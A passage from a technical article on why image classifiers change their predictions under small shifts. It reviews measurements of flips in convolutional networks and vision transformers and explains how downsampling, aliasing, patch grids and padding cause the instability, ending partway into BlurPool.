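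But unfamiliar images can't be the only cause. Azulay and Weiss also trained simple classifiers on the output of individual layers within three networks. Classifiers on early layers changed their predictions on fewer than 5% of one-pixel shifts, and the share rose with depth. All of these classifiers learned from ImageNet photographs, so the difference must come from the processing between layers. Azulay and Weiss attributed it to downsampling combined with nonlinear operations. The more stable classifiers were probably also less accurate, since classifiers on early layers are usually much less accurate than the full network.

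### Whether the black border is a fair test

In *Using Videos to Evaluate Image Model Robustness*, Gu, Yang and colleagues (2019) objected that placing a small photograph on a large canvas makes the test images very different from the training images. As evidence, they cited the experiment with different sizes, in which networks became more stable as the photograph approached its normal size. In their own tests, which moved the crop window and left no empty space, more accurate networks were more robust to shifts. They took this to contradict the view that modern networks are less shift-invariant than older ones.

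The objection explains why the black-border figures are so high, but predictions also change without the border. ResNet-50's flip probability in PyTorch was 20% with the black border and about 70% lower, at 6.1%, with more familiar-looking crops. The headline figures near 30% are therefore a poor guide to how often a classifier flips on ordinary photographs. The least typical crops, however, still flipped almost 30% of the time.

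The crop results are inconclusive about whether newer networks flip more or less often than older ones. The PyTorch networks hardly differed, but in Keras the newer ResNet-50 flipped much more often than VGG16. Gu and colleagues tested a much larger sample, 24 trained models from 12 architectures, but counted only how many correctly classified images stayed correctly classified after the change. This leaves out flips from one wrong label to another and from a wrong label to the right one.

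### Searching for the worst shift

Testing a single random shift measures how often a prediction changes by chance. *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness* (Engstrom, Tran and colleagues, 2017) instead measures how often at least one shift or rotation within a fixed range leads to a wrong label. Its ImageNet tests allowed shifts of up to 24 pixels in each direction and rotations of up to 30 degrees, changes a person would easily notice.

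They searched this range in two main ways. In a worst-of-k test, they drew k random combinations of shift and rotation and kept the one on which the network did worst. In a grid search, they tried every combination of 5 horizontal shifts, 5 vertical shifts and 31 angles, 775 in all. A photograph counted as correct only if the network labelled it correctly every time.

| Test of ResNet-50 on ImageNet | Accuracy |
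|---|---|
| Original photographs | 76.0% |
| One random shift | 73.2% |
| Worst of 25 shifts | 60.4% |
| One random shift and rotation | 63.4% |
| Worst of 10 random shifts and rotations | 47.8% |
| Worst of all 775 shifts and rotations | 31.4% |

These accuracies give only a lower limit on how often predictions change. For shifts alone, accuracy was 15.6 points lower at the worst of 25 positions than on the original photographs, so shifting must have changed the network's prediction for at least 15.6% of them. One random shift lowered accuracy by less than three points, which makes the network look far more stable.

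For a given photograph, the angles that caused errors were scattered, so a network could be right at 10 degrees, wrong at 12 and right again at 14. The standard method of finding adversarial examples therefore worked poorly. It starts from a random point and repeatedly moves in the direction that increases the network's error fastest, so it tends to stop at a small local peak. After 200 steps it had reduced accuracy only to 63.1%, hardly lower than a single random change did, and trying ten random changes worked much better.

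Engstrom and colleagues also tested whether augmentation could solve the problem, and their results broadly agree with the CIFAR-10 experiment. Ordinary random crops helped. The standard network, which was trained with them, was correct in all 25 positions for 80% of the photographs it had originally classified correctly, compared with 64% for a network trained without them. Adding random rotations and larger shifts to the training raised worst-case accuracy over all 775 combinations only from 31.4% to 32.9%, but it also lowered accuracy on the original photographs from 76% to 66%. Stability therefore improved more than the worst-case figures suggest, because the share of originally correct photographs that the network got right under every combination rose from 41% to 50%.

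The same augmentation helped much more when the photographs were on a black canvas, raising the worst-case accuracy for shifts alone from 28.0% to 45.3%. The standard network in this test was trained on photographs with black borders, but without the added range of shifts and rotations.

A more effective method used the worst-of-10 search during training. For each training image, it tried ten random changes and trained the network on the one with the largest error, which made training about six times slower. Worst-case accuracy rose to 52.8% with no loss of accuracy on the original photographs. But almost all the benefit came from rotations. For shifts alone, worst-case accuracy rose only from 60.4% to 61.2%, perhaps because the network had already learned most of what it could about shifts from ordinary random crops.

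A later paper, *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness* (2019), combined worst-case training with a penalty that encourages invariance. It compared this kind of training with specially designed architectures on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, and reported gains in accuracy and robustness.

Training a network to withstand one kind of small change can leave it less stable under another. Engstrom and colleagues tested a handwritten-digit classifier trained on images with slight pixel changes chosen to mislead it. Its accuracy on unaltered digits was 98.7%, close to an ordinary network's 99.3%, but under the worst shift its accuracy was 34.1%, compared with 89.8% for the ordinary network.

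### Networks with much larger training sets

*Generalization to translation shifts* (2022), by Suriya Gunasekar, tested how well networks with different architectures and kinds of data augmentation classify small images placed away from the centre of a larger frame. Gunasekar suggested that with extremely large datasets, robustness might come from the size of the dataset and not from the network's design, because a network that is stable only on familiar images might then find almost every image familiar.

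Shifman and Weiss tested networks of this kind with crop shifts on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. OpenCLIP was trained on two billion image-caption pairs, and DINOv2 on 142 million unlabeled images. The comparison networks were ResNet-50 and two sizes of ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional network, all trained on ImageNet in the usual way.

The table gives their results for one-pixel shifts, including diagonal ones. The last two columns come from a stricter test of the network's internal representation.

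| Network | Accuracy | Label consistency | Worst-case label consistency | Nearest-neighbour consistency | Worst-case nearest-neighbour consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.7% | 94.5% | 86.5% | 76.0% | 46.3% |
| ConvNeXt-T | 78.3% | 96.1% | 89.8% | 83.1% | 59.2% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 83.5% | 97.9% | 94.4% | 86.3% | 65.6% |
| OpenCLIP | 69.3% | 94.4% | 85.4% | 82.0% | 57.0% |
| DINOv2 | 84.1% | 97.6% | 93.5% | 84.8% | 62.4% |

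ResNet-50's flip probability of 5.5% is close to the 6.1% that Azulay and Weiss measured for the PyTorch copy and the 4.8% from ImageNet-P. Although the three tests differ, its flip probability under crop shifts seems to be around 5% or 6%.

DINOv2 flipped less than half as often as ResNet-50, but so did ConvNeXt-L, which had a far smaller training set. DINOv2 and ConvNeXt-L were about equally accurate, and the small differences in their label consistency could be chance, since the test used 1,000 photographs. OpenCLIP had the most training images but was no more stable than ResNet-50. Its label results may not be strictly comparable with the others, because Shifman and Weiss measured its accuracy by comparing each photograph with similar labelled ones instead of training a classifier for it. Even so, nothing in the table suggests that a huge dataset makes labels more stable than one would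 expect from the network's accuracy.

Most of the instability appeared with a one-pixel shift. When Shifman and Weiss raised the maximum shift from one pixel to nine, ConvNeXt-L's flip probability rose only from 2.1% to 3.7%, and DINOv2's from 2.4% to 4.1%. This suggests that flips don't come from objects gradually moving into unfamiliar positions, since one-pixel shifts would then cause far fewer flips than nine-pixel shifts.

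### Labels and representations

Programs often use a pre-trained network only for its internal representation, a list of several hundred or a few thousand numbers, and not to label images. Shifman and Weiss therefore tested whether this representation also stays the same. Some change in the numbers is almost inevitable, so they needed a way to decide when a change was large enough to matter.

Their solution was to compare a photograph's representation with those of 1,300 other images of the same class and find the most similar image, its nearest neighbour. They then shifted the photograph and repeated the comparison. If the nearest neighbour changed, they counted the representation as inconsistent.

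A one-pixel shift changed DINOv2's label 2.4% of the time and its nearest neighbour 15.2% of the time. For about 38% of the photographs, at least one of the possible one-pixel shifts changed the nearest neighbour.

The gap exists mainly because the search requires much finer distinctions than classification does. The 1,000 ImageNet labels cover everything from golf balls to terriers, so the representation of a clear photograph of a golf ball can usually change somewhat without changing the predicted label. In the search, all 1,300 candidates are golf balls. Several may be almost equally similar to the photograph, so a tiny change in its representation can change their order.

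A new nearest neighbour is also not necessarily a mistake, since no image is the correct answer. In one example, Shifman and Weiss took all 1,024 possible crops from a photograph of a baby with a lens cap. The nearest neighbour switched back and forth between four training images, which they noted did resemble the photograph. Such a switch might be harmless in an image search but more serious in a program that relies on exact matches.

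Some of the change in a network's output under a shift occurs because the output encodes the object's position. Lee, Yang and Wang (2020), in *What Does CNN Shift Invariance Look Like?*, placed 200 cut-out objects at every possible position on a white background, which gave them 6.5 million images. They found that a simple classifier using the output of ResNet-50's final layer predicted whether an object was in the left or right half of the image with 99% accuracy, and whether it was in the top or bottom half with 89% accuracy, although ResNet-50 had been trained only to name objects.

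Lee and colleagues also concluded that accurate networks such as ResNet-50 are more fragile under shifts than AlexNet. Their numbers support this only if ResNet-50's final layer is compared with AlexNet's second-last one. In the final layers of both networks, which produce the class scores, ResNet-50 was slightly more stable. For the larger cut-outs, its average similarity to the representation of a centred object was 0.961, compared with 0.955 for AlexNet, where 1 means no change.

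In the table from Shifman and Weiss, the networks rank in almost the same order by label consistency as by accuracy. They observed that accuracy contributes to label stability, and found that DINOv2's labels were less stable on ImageNet-A, a set of especially difficult photographs. By nearest-neighbour consistency, however, OpenCLIP ranks above ResNet-50 despite its lower accuracy. An ordinary image transformer with 76.3% accuracy was the least stable of all, at 71.0% on average and 37.2% in the worst case.

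DINOv2 also shows that a representation can be fairly stable on a task where the predicted labels are often wrong. On Places365, a dataset of scenes such as kitchens and beaches, its accuracy was only 49.0%, but its nearest-neighbour consistency was 88.8%. That was higher than its consistency on ImageNet, though the two scores aren't strictly comparable because the search drew on different images for each dataset.

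Changes in the representation can still affect labels. *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations* found that the average accuracy of classifiers built on CLIP and DINOv2 fell roughly linearly as the representation moved further from that of the original image. Its perturbations included blur, noise and compression but no shifts. *Same Answer, Different Representations*, however, showed that vision-language models can keep the same answer while their internal representations change.

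### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

The newest direct counts come from *Alias-Free ViT*, which tested two sizes of the image transformer XCiT on four datasets. It used random cyclic shifts, often larger than one pixel, so the results aren't comparable with those for crop shifts. The results here are for the ordinary networks, without changes to improve stability. The networks tested on the three smaller datasets were pretrained on ImageNet.

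| Dataset | XCiT-Nano, accuracy | XCiT-Nano, consistency | XCiT-Small, accuracy | XCiT-Small, consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 98.0% | 98.0% | 98.2% | 98.4% |
| Stanford Cars | 92.3% | 95.2% | 92.6% | 95.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 84.3% | 89.4% | 85.6% | 87.4% |
| ImageNet | 70.4% | 83.7% | 82.0% | 91.4% |

Consistency mostly rises with accuracy, but CIFAR-100 is an exception. XCiT-Small was the more accurate of the two networks there, but its predictions flipped more often. It was also more accurate on CIFAR-100 than on ImageNet, yet its flip probability was higher, at 12.6% compared with 8.6%.

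Which transformer is most stable depends on the type of shift. *Alias-Free ViT* also compared the worst-case accuracy of XCiT-Small with that of three other published transformers. The standard ViT-Base lost the most accuracy under crop shifts of up to six pixels, but it did better than the other unmodified networks under shifts of a fraction of a pixel. Those other networks all have features borrowed from convolutional networks.

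Other recent papers measured accuracy or representations instead of flips. *What DINO saw* (2026) used DINOv2 to label the regions of a picture, and a cyclic shift lowered the score only from 0.762 to 0.760, though an average like this can hide flips. *Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?* (2026) rotated images, and the representations from every encoder it tested changed more as the angle increased. DINOv2's changed the most, while those of SigLIP and Qwen2.5-VL-7B changed less.

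*ResVision* (2026) tracked the effect of a shift through an image encoder, the part of a vision-language model that turns a picture into numbers. It moved a pattern of stripes by half a period, so that dark and light stripes changed places. For stripes that repeated every 16 pixels, the distance between the original and shifted representations, on a scale from 0 to 2, was 1.42 after the encoder's first step and 0.07 at the end, so the later layers removed most of the difference. However, stripes are much simpler than photographs, and even a small remaining difference can change an image's nearest neighbour.

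Several of these studies found a regular pattern in the sensitivity. Lee and colleagues mapped how similar a representation stayed at each position of the object, and the map showed a grid. Shifman and Weiss found that DINOv2's probabilities rose and fell repeatedly as the crop moved, which they attributed to transformers cutting an image into separate square patches. *Phase Marginalization for Patch-Grid Instability in Vision Transformers* (2026) also treats the position of the patch grid as a distinct source of instability.

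Alabau-Bosque, Vila-Tomás and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter-Efficient Architectural Modifications for Translation-Invariant CNNs*, replaced the position-dependent final layers of VGG-type networks with averages. This reduced the average relative loss under shifts of up to 50 pixels from 0.09 to 0.05. The remaining loss followed a repeating pattern, depending on whether the shift was a multiple of the network's downsampling step. Unfamiliar photographs can't explain this pattern, because a two-pixel shift is no more familiar to a network than a one-pixel shift.

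## Why downsampling breaks shift invariance

The error rises and falls with the size of a network's downsampling step, which suggests that downsampling is a cause of flips. Signal processing, the theory of how to record and filter signals such as sound and images, explains why.

### Convolution without downsampling

Suppose a convolution has a stride of 1, so it produces a value at every position, and suppose the image wraps around at its edges. Write r(x) for the value of the feature map at position x. A cyclic shift of the image by δ turns the map into r(x − δ). Averaging over all positions then gives the same result as before, because

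Σₓ r(x − δ) = Σₓ r(x).

The shift changes only the order of the terms. The argument still holds with more stride-1 convolutions and with ReLUs (which replace negative values with zero) between layers, because both operations treat every position alike.

The proof, which Azulay and Weiss spelled out, holds for any picture and any training, so it also applies to photographs unlike anything in the training set. They checked it on CIFAR-10 with two networks similar to AlexNet, one with downsampling and one without. Both were about 80% accurate. They shrank the test pictures to sizes the networks had not seen in training and placed them on a black background. The network without downsampling never changed its prediction after a shift. At least on this small dataset, removing downsampling was enough to eliminate flips without reducing accuracy.

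Without downsampling, networks for full-sized photographs require much more computation. A stride of 2 in both directions leaves a quarter of the values for later layers to process.

### What a stride discards

Zhang gave a small example using max-pooling, a common form of downsampling that keeps the largest value in each small window. Here the windows are pairs of neighbouring values, and the input moves one place to the left:

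| | Original | Shifted by one |
|---|---|---|
| Input | 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0 |
| Largest value in each pair | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 |
| Average | 0.5 | 1 |

The two outputs are not shifted copies of each other, and even their averages differ. The stride causes this, not the maximum. If the window moves one place at a time, the original input gives 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1, and shifting the input shifts this row. Max-pooling with a stride of 2 keeps the first, third, fifth and seventh of these values from the original, but the second, fourth, sixth and eighth from the shifted copy.

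A shift of two places would have kept the same values and only moved them one step along. With several downsampling layers, the strides multiply, so exact invariance is guaranteed only for shifts that are multiples of the total stride both horizontally and vertically. Azulay and Weiss put the total stride of InceptionResNet-V2 at 60, so the guarantee covers one in 3,600 possible shifts.

Zhang observed this inside a VGG network trained on CIFAR-10. For every possible cyclic shift, he compared the feature maps of the shifted image with shifted copies of the original maps. They matched perfectly up to the first downsampling step. After it, they matched only for shifts that were multiples of two pixels, and each further step doubled that multiple. The network has five such steps, for a total stride of 32, so by the last layer a match is guaranteed only for multiples of 32 pixels. CIFAR-10 images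 are 32 pixels wide, so those cyclic shifts leave the image unchanged.

### The sampling theorem and shiftability

Downsampling doesn't have to lose this much. According to the sampling theorem, evenly spaced samples determine a signal completely if there are more than two samples for every cycle of its fastest oscillation. With a stride of 2, this requires every pattern in the feature map to take more than four positions to repeat. Faster patterns turn into false slow ones, which is called aliasing. Aliasing also makes a car's wheels seem to turn backwards on film when the camera takes too few frames per second.

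The fastest pattern in a row of values alternates at every position. Sampling it with a stride of 2 produces a constant, and shifting the row by one place changes the constant. The row 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1 has an average of 0.75 and contains an alternating part that subtracts 0.25 at odd-numbered places and adds 0.25 at even-numbered places. Keeping only the odd-numbered places therefore lowers the average to 0.5, and keeping only the even-numbered places raises it to 1, as in the table.

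Blurring the row before downsampling solves the problem in this case. Replacing each value with a weighted average, with a weight of ½ on the value itself and ¼ on each of its two neighbours, removes the alternating part. Downsampling then gives 0.5, 1, 0.5, 1 for the original and 0.75, 0.75, 0.75, 0.75 for the shifted copy. Both average 0.75.

The individual values still differ, and no blur can prevent that. *Truly Shift-Equivariant Convolutional Neural Networks with Adaptive Polyphase Upsampling* (Chaman and Dokmanić, 2021) showed that a one-pixel shift of a perfectly blurred signal should move the downsampled version by half a step, but the grid has no half steps. Ordinary downsampling therefore can't be equivariant to odd shifts. At best, all the discarded values can be worked out from the ones it keeps.

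Simoncelli and colleagues named this weaker property "shiftability" in 1992, and Azulay and Weiss applied it to neural networks. A feature map is shiftable if a fixed formula recovers its value at every position x from the values at the positions xᵢ that survive downsampling:

r(x) = Σᵢ B(x − xᵢ) r(xᵢ).

The function B sets how much each value kept after downsampling contributes at a given distance. By the sampling theorem, such a formula exists if the map contains no oscillations too fast to be sampled at that stride.

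Azulay and Weiss then proved that the sum over the surviving positions is invariant. First, add up the formula over all positions x:

Σₓ r(x) = Σₓ Σᵢ B(x − xᵢ) r(xᵢ) = Σᵢ r(xᵢ) Σₓ B(x − xᵢ) = K Σᵢ r(xᵢ).

The last step works because Σₓ B(x − xᵢ) sums the same function wherever its centre lies, so it equals the same constant K for every i. The left-hand side is the sum over the full map, which a shift doesn't change. The sum over the surviving positions is that total divided by K, so a shift doesn't change it either.

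Detectors in a network should therefore respond broadly. If a feature map responds to a dog's eye only when the eye is exactly in the centre of the detector's field of view, a stride of 2 keeps the response only if the eye falls on an even pixel. If the detector also responds more weakly to nearby positions, some response always remains after downsampling, and with the right falloff the remaining values add up to the same total wherever the eye falls. Azulay and Weiss extended the result to pictures in which different regions shift by different amounts, as when a dog moves its head but not its body, as long as each detector's field of view stays within one region.

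### Why blurring is not enough after a nonlinearity

In a purely linear system, a single blur at the start would be enough. Later filters can rescale the remaining oscillations, but they can't restore those the blur removed. Neural networks, however, have nonlinear operations such as ReLUs between their filters, and these create new fast oscillations. For example, squaring a cosine wave doubles its frequency, since cos²(t) = ½ + ½ cos(2t).

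Azulay and Weiss illustrated this with a row containing a single bright pixel and the same row shifted by one pixel. They blurred both rows with the weights 1, 4, 6, 4, 1, kept every other value, and applied a ReLU with a bias of 5, so that only values above 5 pass.

| Step | Original | Shifted by one | Sums |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1 and 1 |
| After the blur | 0, 1, 4, 6, 4, 1, 0 | 1, 4, 6, 4, 1, 0, 0 | 16 and 16 |
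| After downsampling | 0, 4, 4, 0 | 1, 6, 1, 0 | 8 and 8 |
| After the ReLU | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 6, 0, 0 | 0 and 6 |

The sums agree until the last step. In this example, values above the threshold pass unchanged. A standard ReLU would also subtract the bias, making the final sums 0 and 1, which still differ.

The failure occurs even though the blur had already removed the alternating pattern and the ReLU comes after the downsampling. Azulay and Weiss explained it by showing that downsampling first and then processing the result is equivalent to processing the full-sized map, with the filters' weights spaced further apart, and downsampling at the end. The ReLU leaves a single spike, 0, 0, 0, 6, 0, 0, 0, when applied to the full-sized blurred row, and a stride of 2 keeps or misses that spike depending on the shift.

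Azulay and Weiss constructed a similar failure with the blur replaced by an ideal filter, which removes every oscillation that is too fast and leaves the rest intact. Whether a network has this problem depends on its learned weights and biases. With a bias of zero, the ReLU in the table would have changed nothing. Adding a blur before each downsampling step, as Zhang did, can therefore reduce flips but can't guarantee invariance.

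Nonlinearities also break shift equivariance, even without downsampling, when the image moves by a fraction of a pixel. A ReLU is equivariant to whole-pixel shifts because it handles each position separately. But a half-pixel shift produces new values in between the old ones, and applying a ReLU to these gives a different result from applying it before the shift. Camera movement seldom shifts an image by a whole number of pixels, so tests that use only whole-pixel shifts miss this effect.

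### Patches and position codes in vision transformers

Vision transformers have no max-pooling, but most start with a much larger downsampling step. A standard transformer cuts the image into patches of 16 × 16 pixels and uses the same learned weights to turn each patch into a token, which is a list of numbers. This is a convolution with a filter 16 pixels wide and a stride of 16. After a one-pixel horizontal shift, every patch loses one column of 16 pixels and gains another, and the remaining 240 pixels move to positions with different weights.

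Rojas-Gomez, Lim and colleagues (2023) showed in *Making Vision Transformers Truly Shift-Equivariant* that shifting a row of pixels before cutting it into patches of length L produces exactly L different sets of tokens, ignoring their order, however far the row shifts. An image cut into patches of 16 × 16 pixels has 256 possible sets, so only one shift in 256 keeps the original set.

Satisfying the sampling theorem at a stride of 16 would require a blur that removes all detail repeating more often than every 32 pixels, leaving a photograph 224 pixels wide with about as much detail as a 14 × 14 thumbnail. *Alias-Free ViT* therefore replaced the single large step with a series of convolutions that have smaller strides, so the early layers can use fine detail before it is lost.

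In later layers, global self-attention lets every token draw information from every other and treats all tokens alike, so reordering the tokens only reorders the results. *Harmformer* (2024) points out that this holds for patches but not for pixels. Shifting the image by one pixel replaces the tokens with different ones instead of reordering them.

In *Reviving Shift Equivariance in Vision Transformers*, Ding, Soselia and colleagues (2023) checked each type of layer for shift equivariance. They found it in normalisation, global self-attention and the small networks that process individual tokens, but not in patch embedding or the forms of attention that many newer transformers use to reduce computation. In window attention, for example, tokens exchange information only within fixed blocks, so a shift can put two neighbouring tokens into separate blocks. Some of these transformers also merge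 groups of tokens between stages. Rojas-Gomez and colleagues proved that this merging is another strided convolution, so these models downsample repeatedly, as convolutional networks do.

Position codes are another source of change. Self-attention ignores the order of the tokens, so transformers need another way to represent each patch's position. The original method gives each place in the grid a fixed list of numbers, its position code, and adds it to the token there. Even a shift by exactly one patch changes the result, because the same content receives a different code.

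Relative position codes depend only on the distance between two tokens, so a whole-patch cyclic shift affects them only where patches wrap around the image edges. Two neighbouring patches can end up on opposite sides of the image, where the usual code gives them a large distance. This explains why Ding and colleagues classed a common version as not equivariant, even though *Alias-Free ViT* described relative codes as equivariant at the level of tokens. Rojas-Gomez and colleagues corrected the problem by measuring distances across the wrapped edges.

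However, a network trained with relative codes can still encode absolute position. *What DINO saw* used a linear formula to predict each patch's coordinates from the network's output for that patch, testing on microscope images that look much the same everywhere. On a scale where 1 is a perfect prediction and 0 is no better than guessing the average, the small version of DINOv2, which adds a learned code to each token, scored 0.86. Its successor, DINOv3, uses a relative code and scored 0.97. *INSID3* (2026) also found a stronger positional bias in DINOv3 than in DINOv2. CLIP and a transformer trained on ImageNet labels both use learned absolute codes, but they scored only 0.12 and 0.07. The type of training seems to matter more than the type of code.

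Even when an object's position can be read from a network's outputs, shifts need not change the predicted label often. The coordinates in these outputs change gradually across the image, so moving an object by one pixel should barely affect them. Labels from DINOv2 were about as stable under crop shifts as those from an equally accurate convolutional network. Position codes are more likely to affect predictions under large shifts, and the patch grid under small ones.

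*Phase Marginalization for Patch-Grid Instability in Vision Transformers* gives a rough idea of how much the grid's position matters. It used DINOv3 to label every pixel of street scenes and averaged the network's results over four grid positions. This raised the score, which measures overlap with the correct regions, from 52.90 to 53.53 out of 100. Averaging over four ordinary whole-pixel shifts gave 53.22, so only part of the gain came from choosing the grid positions systematically. The gain is small, but a score averaged over many pixels can hide changes that cancel out.

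### Image borders

The proof for stride-1 networks relies on the image wrapping around, but most networks surround it with zeros instead. Zero padding lets filters work at the border but also makes the border different from the interior.

In *On Translation Invariance in CNNs*, Kayhan and van Gemert (2020) showed how much a network can gain from this difference. They placed the same small picture in either the top-left or the bottom-right corner of a black image and trained a network to identify the corner. The network had a single 5 × 5 filter, no downsampling, and a final step that kept only the largest response in the image. It made no mistakes, even though a network with this design should have been unable to do the task.

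A convolutional network can distinguish an object in the top-left corner from one in the bottom-right because not every filter weight reaches every pixel. In one dimension, a filter with five weights normally passes all five over each pixel. If its centre must stay inside the image, only three reach the outermost pixel and four reach the next. A filter can learn to place its response slightly to the upper left of whatever it detects. The response to an object in the top-left corner then falls outside the image and is lost, while the response to one in the bottom-right corner remains.

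Kayhan and van Gemert then tested whether networks use position when the task doesn't require it. Their networks had to classify images by whether a red block was to the left or right of a green one. In training, the blocks were always near the top of the image for one answer and near the bottom for the other. One test set kept this arrangement and another reversed it.

| Treatment of the border | Accuracy, same arrangement | Accuracy, reversed arrangement |
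|---|---|---|
| No padding | 100.0% | 0.2% |
| Usual zero padding | 99.8% | 8.4% |
| Wrap-around padding | 73.7% | 73.7% |
| Enough zeros for every weight to reach every pixel | 89.7% | 89.7% |

Networks with no padding or the usual amount had learned almost nothing but position, which networks using the other two methods couldn't use. Wrapping the image around lowered accuracy, probably because it can place a block from one side of the image next to a block from the other.

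The effect extends beyond the edge of the picture because each layer passes information from the border further inwards. A ResNet-18 could still distinguish the two corners when a black margin of 128 pixels separated them from the border. In a photograph 224 pixels wide, no pixel is more than 112 pixels from the border. *Position, Padding and Predictions* (2021) also identified zero padding as a key source of position information and found that networks encode more of this information when the padding is two pixels wide.

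Borders and downsampling seem to contribute to flips largely independently. On a 200-category subset of ImageNet, Kayhan and van Gemert compared predictions for pairs of copies of an image, shifted diagonally by up to 64 pixels. An ordinary ResNet-50 gave both copies the same label 90.2% of the time. Extra padding raised this by 1.2 percentage points, blurring before downsampling raised it by 1.5, and using both raised it by 2.5, almost the sum of the two. But accuracy on the shifted images also improved, so part of the gain in consistency may reflect better classifiers.

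### Whether trained networks avoid aliasing

A network could in principle learn to blur its own feature maps before downsampling, since a blur is just a convolution with suitable weights, but its architecture can prevent this. *An Effective Anti-Aliasing Approach for Residual Networks* (2020) noted that some paths through a ResNet contain only 1 × 1 convolutions, which process each position separately and so can't average neighbouring values. *Impact of Aliasing on Generalization in Deep Convolutional Networks* (2021) added that a filter's size limits how well it can remove high frequencies. *Studying inductive biases in image classification task* (2022) trained larger, 5 × 5 filters placed before a downsampling step in ResNet-50, and they removed the high frequencies while also detecting features.

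Ribeiro and Schön (2021), in *How Convolutional Neural Networks Deal with Aliasing*, measured how much aliasing remains in an ordinary trained network. They split the feature maps of a ResNet-34 into waves of different frequencies before and after each of its seven downsampling steps. With a stride of 2 in both directions, four waves from the original map combine into each wave of the smaller one, and only one of the four has the correct frequency. They counted a wave as aliased if any of the other three contributed more than a tenth of the strongest wave in the smaller map.

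By this measure, roughly half of the waves were aliased. Most of these were mixtures of several original waves, which makes the originals harder to separate. Aliasing was most common in the last layers. The exact share depends on the threshold, but the network clearly hadn't learned to prevent aliasing.

Ribeiro and Schön found that aliasing was almost equally common in images the network classified correctly and in those it got wrong, and concluded that it has little to do with whether a classification is correct. They didn't shift the images, so their result isn't direct evidence about flips. But it suggests how a network can be both accurate and unstable, if aliasing changes the features without making them less useful on average.

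One proposal is that networks cope with aliasing by spreading information over many channels, the parallel feature maps within a layer. If one channel discards the even positions, for example, another can keep them by using the same filter shifted by one pixel. In a test with 400 kinds of wave patterns, a small ResNet identified 99.2% correctly even though more than half of its internal waves were aliased. Adding channels helped, but adding layers did not. Keeping the information doesn't by itself make a network shift invariant, because a shift may move the information to different channels, and later layers then have to learn that both versions mean the same thing.

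Training against adversarial examples may reduce aliasing. *Fix your downsampling ASAP!* (2023) cites earlier measurements in which networks trained this way had less aliasing in their downsampling layers than ordinary networks. But when Ribeiro and Schön gave an ordinary network adversarial images, aliasing increased only slightly, so it is probably not the main weakness that such images exploit.

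### From changed features to changed labels

A shift that leaves the final features exactly the same can't change the predicted label. If the features do change, the label changes only when another label's score overtakes the original label's. How often that happens depends on the learned weights and the photographs, so it has to be measured rather than derived from theory.

Gruver, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance*, measure how strongly a network's output responds to a shift, whether or not the label changes. They move the image by a tiny distance t, shift the output back if it is a feature map, subtract the original output and divide by t. As t approaches zero, this quantity approaches the Lie derivative. Its squared size, averaged over images and divided by the number of outputs, is the local equivariance error, which is zero for a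 perfectly equivariant network.

Because it is a derivative, it obeys the chain rule. For a layer h followed by a layer f,

L(f ∘ h)(x) = (Lf)(h(x)) + df · (Lh)(x),

where L is the Lie derivative and df describes how f responds to small changes in its input. The total error is thus the error that f adds plus the error from h, after f has amplified or weakened it. This makes it possible to trace the error to individual layers.

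In the convolutional networks that Gruver and colleagues examined, much of the error came from downsampling and nonlinearities. In vision transformers, the patch embedding was the largest single source, and normalisation, self-attention and the small token-wise networks contributed about equally to the rest. Ding and colleagues had found that these last three cause no error, but only for shifts that move whole tokens. Gruver and colleagues used shifts far smaller than a pixel, for which every nonlinear step can cause aliasing.

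They also calculated the error that aliasing alone produces. Each wave contributes in proportion to its squared strength times the squared difference between its true and false frequencies, so strong, fine patterns add the most error. The breakdown by layer in ResNet-50 was almost the same for rotation and scaling as for shifts, although convolution has no built-in protection against rotation or scaling. This supports aliasing as a common cause.

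Across 410 pre-trained classifiers, the more accurate ones generally had lower errors under shifts. At a given accuracy, convolutional networks did no better than transformers. Adding a blur to ResNet-50 reduced the error, but larger models, more training data and better training methods often reduced it more. One of these methods relied on blending images and pasting parts of one into another, which has no obvious connection with shifts. Networks evidently learn to compensate for much of the aliasing their architecture causes.

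What the networks learn is less reliable on unfamiliar images. The error was higher on ImageNet's test images than on its training images, and higher still on tissue samples and retinal scans. The increases were similar for convolutional networks and transformers. This agrees with Azulay and Weiss's finding that predictions change more often on unusual photographs.

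## Retraining networks with blur before downsampling

If aliasing causes flips, reducing it should make them rarer. Zhang tested this by adding a fixed blur to the downsampling steps of existing networks and retraining them. Because the rest of each design stayed the same, the experiment also shows whether the blur changes accuracy on clean and corrupted images.

### How BlurPool works

Early convolutional networks did blur their feature maps, because they used average pooling, which replaces each window of values with its mean. Max-pooling later displaced it because it usually gave more accurate networks. Researchers treated the two as alternatives, but Zhang found a way to combine them. He placed a blur between the two steps of max-pooling:

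largest value at every position → blur → keep every second value.

Zhang called the last two steps BlurPool. For a convolution with a stride of 2, he ran the convolution at every position, applied the ReLU and then used BlurPool. He replaced average pooling with BlurPool directly, because average pooling is already a weak blur.

He tried three filters on ImageNet. Each replaces a value with a weighted average of nearby values, horizontally and vertically. The table gives each filter's weights, which are divided by their sum, and the share of a repeating pattern that remains after blurring in one direction.

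| Filter | Weights | Repeats every 2 positions | Repeats every 3 positions | Repeats every 8 positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rect-2 | 1, 1 | 0% | 50% | 92% |
| Tri-3 | 1, 2, 1 | 0% | 25% | 85% |
| Bin-5 | 1, 4, 6, 4, 1 | 0% | 6% | 73% |

By the sampling theorem, an ideal filter for a stride of 2 would remove everything in the first two pattern columns and keep everything in the last. The stronger filters remove more of what causes aliasing, but also more useful detail.

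The row of values from the earlier max-pooling example, 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1, shows the effect. After blurring and downsampling, it gives:

| Filter | Original | Shifted by one | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 |
| Tri-3 | 0.5, 1, 0.5, 1 | 0.75, 0.75, 0.75, 0.75 | 0.25 |
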